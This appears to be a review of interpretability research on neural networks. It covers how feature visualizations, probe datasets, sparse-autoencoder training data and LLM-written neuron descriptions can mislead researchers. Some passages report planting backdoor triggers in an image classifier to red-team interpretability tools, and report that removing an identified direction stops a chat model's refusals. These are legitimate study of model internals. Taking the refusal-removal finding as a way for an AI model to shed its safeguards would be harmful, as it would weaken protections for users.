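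A single generated image can mislead even when it looks clear. The image for one unit in Olah's study looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The researchers then generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

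Researchers still need regularizers when they visualize SAE directions instead of neurons. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes SAE directions with a smoothness penalty, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies SAE directions in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It keeps four of the classical techniques and adds two penalties, because the search can otherwise push the image decoder outside its normal range.

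*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces the goal of maximizing the unit's activation. It looks for an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, with more weight on the activations that matter to the chosen unit. This discourages the repeated patterns common in older visualizations. But for a unit inside the network, the reference images are the patches of training images that activate it most, so the picture again depends on a stimulus set and is unlikely to show a feature missing from those patches.

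Zhou and colleagues still aim for high activation, but they sample a range of images instead of searching for a single best one. They draw images with probability proportional to p(x) exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is the image's probability under a diffusion model, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. They tested this on 100 SAE-type features of DINOv3, a vision network. Raters who didn't know which method had produced the images scored how clearly each set showed a common idea, on a scale from 1 to 4. Human raters gave the new method 2.92 on average, compared with 1.92 for a form of activation maximization and 1.95 for a method that steers a generator through text prompts. Activations were broadly similar across the three methods.

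Those scores measure how clear the pictures look, and a model trained on natural images should make them clearer whether or not they describe the unit accurately. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. They similarly criticize text prompts for confining the search to images that a prompt can specify. In one demonstration, they added a second goal of matching a fixed caption. As they increased its influence, the images changed completely while the unit's activation stayed between about 16 and 18.

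### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

A good visualization should help someone predict how a unit will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with units in InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% with ordinary photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesized images and 73% for photographs.

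The pictures therefore carry information about a unit, but people learned more from looking through a dataset. The test probably favoured photographs somewhat, because the new images were photographs too. It was also fairly easy, since one of the two new images had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants. The visualization method dates from 2017, so newer ones might do better.

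Gondur and colleagues used a similar task with their models of V4 neurons, but with photographs as the references. People did best when they saw both preferred and anti-preferred images. Seeing only one kind helped no more than seeing none. For artificial units, preferred images alone worked about as well as both kinds together. The study covered only ten model neurons and ten artificial units, but it suggests that showing only the top images, as is common in work on artificial networks, could work less well for the brain.

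Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network processes a visualization in the same way as the photographs it is supposed to explain. They visualized the output units of InceptionV1, each of which stands for a known category, and compared the activations that visualizations and photographs produced in earlier layers. Through the first two thirds of the network, a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph from an unrelated category was. The similarity rose only in the last third. An image can therefore activate the "cat" unit even though the network processes it differently from a photograph of a cat through most of its layers.

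They also proved a limit on what can be reliably inferred about a unit from the image that maximizes its activation. Two units can have the same highest and lowest activations, produced by the same images, and still differ on almost everything else. One might respond strongly to half of all photographs, and the other to hardly any. From those images and activations alone, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between the two activations. Nor can any method guarantee to tell whether a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. This remains true if the unit is known to be convex, or to be part of a trained neural network.

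The proof concerns the worst case. Real units are evidently more regular than that, because Borowski's participants could not otherwise have reached 82%. But the proof means that the picture alone can't show whether a particular unit is one of the regular ones. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can change its visualizations while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost the same. They recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

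### Optimized text

Researchers can search for the text that most activates a unit in a language model, but they can't adjust text in tiny steps as they can pixels, because text consists of separate tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common solution is to use the gradient to estimate which token replacements would raise the activation, run the most promising ones through the model, keep the best and repeat.

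Without constraints, this usually produces gibberish, a string of unrelated word fragments and punctuation that activates the unit strongly but tells a reader very little. The usual remedy is a fluency constraint. The search then maximizes

a(x) + λ log p(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation on text x, p(x) is the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and λ sets how much fluency counts. With λ at zero, the result is gibberish again. With a very large λ, it is common, predictable text that has little to do with the unit.

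By Zhou's argument, the fluency term is a prior. It favours text to which the language model assigns a high probability, which suits a unit that responds to a topic or a turn of phrase, but would steer the search away from the right answer for a unit that responds to garbled characters or broken computer code. Running the search with several values of λ at least shows how much activation is lost with each gain in fluency.

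## Probe datasets in the study of artificial networks

When researchers study a unit in an artificial network, the stimulus set is the probe dataset they run through the model. Somebody chose the images in that dataset, often because they were available or already had labels. The influence of that choice is easy to overlook when the dataset is large, because a hundred thousand photographs look more like a fair sample of the visual world than 18 tilted bars do.

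Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the common procedure as

ĉ = argmax over c in C of sim(f, c; D).

Here f is the unit's activation, C is a list of candidate concepts, and D is the probe dataset. The function sim measures how closely the presence of a concept c matches the unit's activation across D. The answer ĉ is therefore the concept in C that best matches the unit's activation across D, and the researcher chooses both C and D.

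### A fixed list of concepts

The method in Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* (2017) makes these choices explicit. Its dataset, Broden, merges several collections of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. It covers 1,197 concepts. The method labels each unit of an image network in four steps:

1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
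2. Mark the regions of each image where the activation is above that threshold.
3. For each concept, add up the area where the marked regions overlap the labelled ones, and divide it by the total area that either covers. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The cutoff for matching a unit to a concept is low: if their regions have the same total area, an overlap of about 8% of that area is enough. Even so, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that few units pass in the network that scored as most interpretable, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. In response to concerns about the cutoff, Bau and colleagues note that changing it doesn't change the ranking of networks. That supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't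 make an individual label more reliable.

If the right concept is not on the list of concepts, the unit may get no label, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. It may also get the label of an overlapping concept that is on the list, which is worse because it looks like a success. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

A test with human raters gives some idea of how much the list matters. The raters judged labels for units that people had been able to interpret in the five convolutional layers of a scene-recognition network, which apply the same small filters all over the image. They accepted the method's label for 71% of these units in the last layer but only 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure in the first layer to Broden's limited range of colours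 and textures. Later methods let a language model write the description, which removes the fixed list, but the results still depend on the dataset.

### The same network with two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept the network and the method the same and changed only the probe images. They labeled 123 units of a scene classifier using two parts of Broden, ADE20k with 19,733 images and Pascal with 10,103. For 60 of the units, the two labels were very different. Unit 239, for instance, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other units received similar labels, such as "plant" and "potted plant".

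A unit labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with another dataset might respond to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one dataset usually had an intersection over union (IoU) below 0.04 in the other. This is limited evidence against a response to both, because a unit can score this low on a concept it detects. The unit's marked regions always cover 0.5% of the dataset, so a concept that covers less than about 0.02% of it can't reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the unit detects every instance. Horses might be too rare in ADE20k to reach it. The activation threshold that marks the top 0.5% also depends on the dataset. If a unit responds most to dogs and somewhat less to woollen rugs, a dataset without dogs will have rugs in its top 0.5%.

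The frequency of a concept can differ greatly between datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a classifier's "corn field" category as a weighted sum of concepts, "dog" was among the most important concepts when they used Pascal but not when they used ADE20k.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested TCAV, which finds a direction in a network's activations that separates images with a given concept from images without it. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet each direction detected its concept fairly well within its own dataset. They tested each method on only one network. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, which is sensible for explaining ordinary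 behaviour but less helpful for predicting what the network will do with unusual inputs.

Some of the disagreement between datasets may be sampling error, which is large for rare concepts. A common measure of how well a unit matches a concept is AUROC, the chance that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. Yan and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured value lies within

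√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

of the true one, where n is the number of images and ρ is the share that contain the concept. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.03 if half the images contain the concept. If one in a thousand does, it is 0.43, which is useless on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect match gives 1. This is a worst-case bound, so typical errors will be smaller.

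Yan and colleagues suggest relabelling the unit on many random resamples of the probe dataset and reporting a set of likely concepts instead of one. Their guarantee that this set contains the right concept assumes that the concept is on the list of candidate concepts and that the images are independent draws from a single distribution. Resampling ADE20k shows how stable a label is within ADE20k, but not whether Pascal would produce a different one.

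Very small changes to the probe images can also change the labels. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added faint random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This changed the labels of up to 28% of the units in the deeper layers, although the network was the same. Some of these changes were probably swaps between labels with nearly equal scores.

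### One BERT neuron, three apparent meanings

The best-known demonstration of this problem is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model whose final layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. What neuron 221 seemed to encode depended on where the sentences came from.

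| Source of the sentences | Number of sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | asking what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | historical events, with a date at the start |
| Online novels | 198,085 | someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

A researcher who had looked only at the Quora questions would have had a clear, apparently well-supported description of the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

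To find out how common this was, the team added a fourth dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 top-activating sets and 14% of the 29 random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But a neuron's pattern often changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

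The annotators also judged 33 sets of sentences for random directions in the 768-dimensional space, and both found a pattern in 82% of them. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special meaning. Bau and colleagues, by contrast, had detected 80% fewer distinct concepts in an image network after replacing the units of one layer with random combinations of them. But their method required a match with a listed concept across a whole dataset, while an annotator needed only something that a few of ten sentences shared.

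Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion through the geometry of BERT's activations. They distinguish three ways in which a concept such as mathematics could appear there:

- **A global concept** has a direction. Starting from any sentence and moving that way, one finds more and more sentences about mathematics.
- **A dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the trend holds only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
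- **A local concept** is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

The four datasets occupy largely separate regions, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The top Quora sentences for neuron 221 lie at the far edge of the Quora region in that neuron's direction. These sentences share a topic because neighbouring sentences tend to have similar meanings. The far edge of the region for novels is elsewhere, and the sentences there share a different topic. Neither topic is necessarily what changes along the whole direction.

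To look for global concepts, the team sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. This is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some global directions seem to exist, but most trends found in one dataset did not hold across all of them. The words with the most consistent trends were mainly common ones such as "can", "is" and "was".

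The evidence for the role of local clusters is weaker. The team measured how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are very low. The illusion itself is better supported, and it persisted when the team removed the 10% of sentences furthest from the rest. The full analysis covered only the last layer of one fairly old model.

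### Training data for sparse autoencoders

The dataset used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) determines the directions it finds, and researchers often use another dataset to describe those directions. To isolate the effect of the training data, Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on activations from a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. For one, they used the model's activations on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and for the other, its activations on a million conversations with chatbots. They gave both SAEs 32,768 directions and trained each on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

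Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance in activations from its own kind of text and about 75% from the other kind. The two differed much more in how well they captured refusal, the model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Earlier work had found a single "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 directions from the Pile SAE to approximate this direction better than a single direction from the chat SAE did.

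The two SAEs would also lead a researcher to different descriptions of what the model encodes. The chat SAE had a direction that was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. The closest direction in the Pile SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and seemed to track mentions of harm in general. Removing the chat SAE's direction from the model's activations stopped refusals more effectively than removing the Pile SAE's. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE trained on it to use one of its limited number of directions for them.

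The training text mattered more than the choice of model for capturing the refusal direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base model's activations on chat data captured it better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset, and two SAEs can differ even when trained on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and in one large case found that they shared just 30% of their directions. This is less of a concern here because Kissane and colleagues used an older type of SAE that Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable, and because a difference of one direction against more than 32 is large. Repeating the experiment with several SAEs per dataset would still be useful.

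Later work suggests that an SAE trained on general text misses less than this comparison implies. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on general text using six models from three families, then applied them to chat models and chat data. Reconstruction became only about 7–8% worse. In one chat model, the 64 SAE directions that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests approximated the refusal direction rather poorly (cosine similarity 0.51), but removing this approximation stopped refusals about as well as removing the true direction. The two studies are compatible, because an SAE trained on general text can contain what is needed to control refusal but spread it over so many directions that a researcher who reads them one at a time could easily miss it.

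### Planted triggers

Researchers can't easily tell what a probe dataset has missed, because nobody has a complete list of what a network has learned. One solution is to plant something in the network and see whether other people can find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 associations in an image classifier by altering a small fraction of its training images. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network output "bullfrog" wherever it appeared in a photograph. Others were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, or ordinary objects, such as a fork. The network's accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

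A method that only sorts or highlights existing images cannot reveal a trigger that none of those images contain. For example, a unit that also responds to an emoji may look like an ordinary frog detector on every photograph in the dataset. A large enough collection of ordinary photographs would, however, include a trigger such as a fork.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 highlighting methods on images that already contained the trigger, which gave the methods an advantage. Most still struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector. The team then tested nine methods that synthesize images or build new combinations of existing ones, without access to the trigger. Groups of 100 people tried to identify the trigger from the results, choosing among eight options. The best methods did clearly better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none led people to the right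 answer more than half the time on average, and none worked reliably for styles.

Synthesis can therefore find things that a dataset lacks, but not reliably. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the test used only 12 triggers. The test was also easier than a real search, because planted associations tend to be unusually strong and the participants had the right answer in front of them.

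### How far a broad corpus helps

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) argue that their large, mixed corpus avoids most of the problems caused by narrow datasets. They took the 20 most activating prompts for each neuron from a sample of 10,000 from the Pile, and counted how many of the Pile's component collections contributed to each of 50 sets of top prompts. Every set drew on at least two collections, and most drew on three to five. A pattern that holds across code, books and academic papers is better evidence of what a neuron encodes than one found only in Quora questions. However, they deliberately chose neurons that each promote one particular word, and these probably behave more consistently than most. They also note that a misleading pattern could still appear if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

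The BERT results suggest that pooling datasets could often hide a pattern. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. If the two datasets had been pooled, the top ten would have come entirely from one of them, and the other's pattern would have been missed. Keeping the datasets separate and comparing them, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, would reveal the conflict.

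Broader datasets seem to make SAE results more stable. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured the share of directions that two SAEs had in common when only their starting weights differed. They expected this share to be highest for SAEs trained on text generated by the model itself. It was higher than for SAEs trained on collections of instructions, at 29% compared with 13% to 22% in one model. But in each of five other models, at least one of two broad web corpora did slightly better than the model's own text, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the diversity of those corpora.

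Stability doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the rare concepts, though. A larger SAE has room for more directions, but *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how it could use them on a common feature that varies continuously, like an angle around a circle. The SAE can keep lowering its error by dividing the circle into ever smaller arcs instead of learning something rarer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that reconstruction quality levels off early as data is added, while reproducible directions need considerably more data. A researcher who stops adding data when the reconstruction looks good may therefore not get reproducible directions.

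Even a broad corpus covers only part of what a unit can respond to. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tested every word in BERT's vocabulary on a sample of its neurons. On average, the word that activated a neuron most produced about 3% of the activation that an optimized input did. This figure exaggerates the practical gap, because the optimized inputs were blends that no real text could produce, and whole sentences might activate the neurons more than single words do.

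Rarity is the more practical limit. If a concept appears in one of every 100,000 texts, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Adding more of the relevant text helps. Kissane and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which extra text about biological weapons led an SAE to learn more directions related to them. But researchers can do this only for concepts they already suspect the model has learned, much like an experimenter choosing stimuli by hand.

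## How automated descriptions are written and scored

Large language models have too many units for people to describe by hand, so researchers now use a second language model to write the descriptions. Most of this work follows a pipeline that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They applied it to 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. The pipeline first summarizes a neuron's responses in a short text, then predicts the responses from that text alone. Information can be lost in either step.

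### From excerpts to a score

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*:

1. Researchers run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they keep the five excerpts with the highest activations, which leaves out the weaker ones.
2. GPT-4, the explainer, reads these five excerpts with the neuron's activation beside each token and writes a short description. It can't notice a pattern that appears only across dozens of excerpts, and it has to omit anything that takes too long to state.
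3. GPT-4, now acting as the simulator, reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new excerpts. Even a correct description fails here if the simulator can't apply it.
4. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

This correlation is the simulation score,

r = Cov(a, â) / (σ(a) σ(â)),

where a is the real activation on each token, â is the predicted one, and σ is the standard deviation over all tokens in the test excerpts. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave r unchanged, so the description doesn't have to convey how strong the activations are.

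The simulator can fail on a description that seems clear. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, give the example of an SAE direction whose description begins "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". A model that only had to judge whether highlighted text fitted the description was right 97% of the time. But the simulation score was 0.19, because the simulator had to work out which parts of each URL would activate the direction.

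The choice of test excerpts also affects the score. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adapted the pipeline to SAE directions. Like Bills and colleagues, they tested each description on five excerpts with high activations and five random ones. Ten random excerpts would rarely include a strong activation, so they would provide little information about most units. Scores were clearly lower when Cunningham and colleagues used only random excerpts.

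OpenAI's announcement of the original project reports that the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. It suggests that some neurons may respond to many unrelated things, or to a single concept that people have no word for.

However, a low score can also reflect how the data is presented to the explainer. Lee and colleagues gave it the excerpts as ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens, instead of text with a number after every token. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the format made no significant difference, and the average stayed at about 0.12. A correlation of 0.12 corresponds to less than 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations.

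### A unit that responds to legal text and rhymes

A description can miss most of what a unit responds to and still score well. For example, suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on the 1% of tokens that belong to legal text, 4 on another 5% that belong to rhymes, and 0 on everything else.

The 60,000 excerpts contain 3.84 million tokens, of which 38,400 are legal text. These tokens take up at least 600 excerpts, so the five excerpts with the highest activations all contain legal text. The explainer therefore writes "legal text" and doesn't mention rhymes, although legal text makes up only one sixth of the tokens that activate the unit.

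The unit's mean activation is 0.01 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.3, and its variance is 0.01 × 100 + 0.05 × 16 − 0.3² = 1.71. If the simulator predicts 1 on legal text and 0 elsewhere, the variance of its predictions is 0.0099 and their covariance with the real activations is 0.097. The score is therefore

r = 0.097 / √(1.71 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.75.

| Description | Active tokens covered | Correlation over all tokens |
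|---|---|---|
| "legal text" | 1 in 6 | 0.75 |
| "rhymes" | 5 in 6 | 0.65 |
| "legal text or rhymes" | all | 0.91 |

"Rhymes" covers five times as many active tokens as "legal text" but gets a lower score, because strong activations contribute far more to a correlation than weak ones. Even the complete description scores only 0.91 if the simulator predicts the same activation for both kinds of text.

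Testing on five top excerpts and five random ones almost completely hides the omission. Suppose legal text and rhymes each fill whole excerpts. Then the top five are all legal text, and there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of the random five rhyme. In that case, "legal text" scores a perfect 1. If one random excerpt rhymes and the other four leave the unit inactive, the score is still 0.97.

### Checking the most confident descriptions

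Even the best-scoring descriptions may have omissions this large, so they need a separate test. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that scored at least 0.8. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

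For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. The neurons activated on 64% of these (the precision). The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neurons, and the descriptions covered only 50% of it (the recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but did in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

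This test counts any activation above zero, however weak, so it is strict about recall. "Legal text" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 17% for the invented unit. Counting weak activations can't explain the low precision, since it can only raise precision. Huang and colleagues point out that a random excerpt rarely contains the word that would expose a mistake in a description. For example, suppose a neuron activates on "2000" but its description also mentions "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts have only about a 0.5% chance of including it.

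They also tested whether the model uses neurons for the concepts their descriptions name. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons carries the year, replacing their activations with those from the same sentence about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly selected ones. Neurons selected for being active on the relevant words and inactive on others had a much larger effect. But no single neuron changed the answer in any of the tasks, which suggests that part of the problem is describing neurons one at a time.

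### Cheaper scores and weaker activations

Predicting a number for every token is expensive, which is one reason simulation tests use so few excerpts. Paulo and colleagues instead ask a scorer model yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer reads a description and an excerpt and decides whether the excerpt activates the unit. In fuzzing, it sees an excerpt with some tokens highlighted and decides whether they fit the description. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer for all three methods, scoring 100,000 SAE directions costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing, and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

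The lower cost doesn't seem to make the scores less useful. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The same description can still get different results on different measures, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one.

Scoring that takes less compute also makes it practical to test descriptions on weak activations. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 excerpts, taken either from the highest activations or from the whole range, then tested the descriptions on excerpts from every tenth of that range. Descriptions based on top excerpts had a median fuzzing accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.76 for those based on a random sample of activating excerpts. The medians are close, but the choice of excerpts can change individual descriptions a great deal.

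For one direction, the explainer saw only the top excerpts and described buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. That description had a detection accuracy of 0.74. A sample of the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and the description based on it scored 0.93. For another direction, the top excerpts were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89. Given the wider sample, the explainer wrote a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

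If the explainer received 40 excerpts chosen at random from the invented unit's activations, about 33 would contain rhymes and 7 would contain legal text. A good explainer might name both, while a weaker one might look for a common feature and answer "formal or structured language".

Paulo and colleagues also compared descriptions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Llama model and a person. All three sets had median fuzzing accuracies of 0.75 or 0.76. The human descriptions scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 against about 0.30, but this comparison used only 100 directions. More capable models may well write better descriptions, but they can't describe activating text they never see unless they can also design their own test inputs.

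Even yes-or-no tests can be too easy. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, uses the example of a unit that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". Most SAE directions activate on less than 0.1% of text, so a random excerpt that doesn't activate this unit is unlikely to contain "stop". The scorer therefore rarely has to distinguish "don't stop" from "bus stop", and the broad description looks accurate. A fairer test would include similar excerpts that don't activate the unit, such as ones containing "bus stop".

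### Describing a unit by its effect on the output

Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE direction that makes the model produce words about reputation, but they found no simple description of the inputs that activate it. They also found a slight negative correlation between the scores of a direction's input and output descriptions. A direction may therefore be meaningful even if its input description scores poorly.

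Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose "trade war" unit showed how far inputs and effects can differ, compared two ways of describing a unit's effects. One multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, to find the tokens the unit promotes or suppresses. The other amplifies the unit while the model reads a few short texts, then records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a description. Neither method requires searching a large dataset for text that activates the unit.

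Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group produced a higher average activation. In the output test, a judge model read three sets of texts, one written while the researchers amplified the unit and two written while they amplified other units. The judge then picked the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of being right by guessing.

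Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test, and those based on effects usually did better on the output test. The gaps varied, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points at most. Combining the two sources generally gave the best results on both tests. However, the input test is lenient because it doesn't check whether anything outside the description also activates the unit. For example, "legal text" would easily pass for the invented unit.

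The researchers also read the input and output descriptions of 100 SAE directions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one. In the remaining 13%, the two had no clear relation.

Output descriptions can also help researchers find inputs that a dataset lacks. Some SAE directions are called "dead" because nothing in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled dead directions and built about 1,600 prompts for each, using the tokens and descriptions from their output methods. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, 62% of the sampled directions activated on at least one prompt. In the MLP layers, which transform each token's activations separately, 9% did. One activation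 in about 1,600 attempts is weak evidence that a direction matters, but it shows that some input can activate it.

These methods also limit which descriptions can be proposed, because they start from tokens in the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore expect them to struggle with features that words don't naturally express, such as a token's position in the text.

### High scores without reading the description

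A score should measure how much the description helps someone predict the unit's behavior. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how well simple rules could do when they used neither the description nor the words in the excerpts.

Chen studied fuzzing results for SAE directions in GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions and scores. In activating excerpts, the code that prepares these tests highlights tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's peak. For non-activating excerpts, it takes the average number of tokens with any activation in an activating excerpt, rounds it up, and highlights that many tokens. The non-activating excerpts therefore have more highlighted tokens, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

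A rule that only counts highlighted tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating excerpts, so guessing gives 0.5. The rule had some advantage because Chen supplied the number of tokens the code highlights in non-activating excerpts. A rule without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 new directions, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

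Simple rules can also score well on simulation tests without any knowledge of what the neuron responds to. Neuronpedia's activating excerpts are usually centred on the strongest activation, so predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.732. In a sample of 400 neurons from Bills and colleagues' data, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting 1 throughout the five top excerpts and 0 throughout the random ones, which only requires knowing which excerpts are which, gave 0.227.

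The language models didn't necessarily use these shortcuts. When Chen gave both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of highlighting, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but that of one of the original scorers, a Llama model, barely changed. Chen also cut new excerpts at random positions, so that the middle token was no longer a clue. On these excerpts, a commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at an average of 0.331 when it was given the correct descriptions, and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain useful information, but a high score on the original data is poor evidence of how much they contain.

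Comparisons between units may be more reliable than the scores themselves. For 49 directions, the commercial model's scores on the original and new excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen found no clear evidence that the shortcut had changed the ranking. But the same test also failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had added on purpose, so it is only limited evidence that the ranking is reliable. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can get on the same excerpts without the description.

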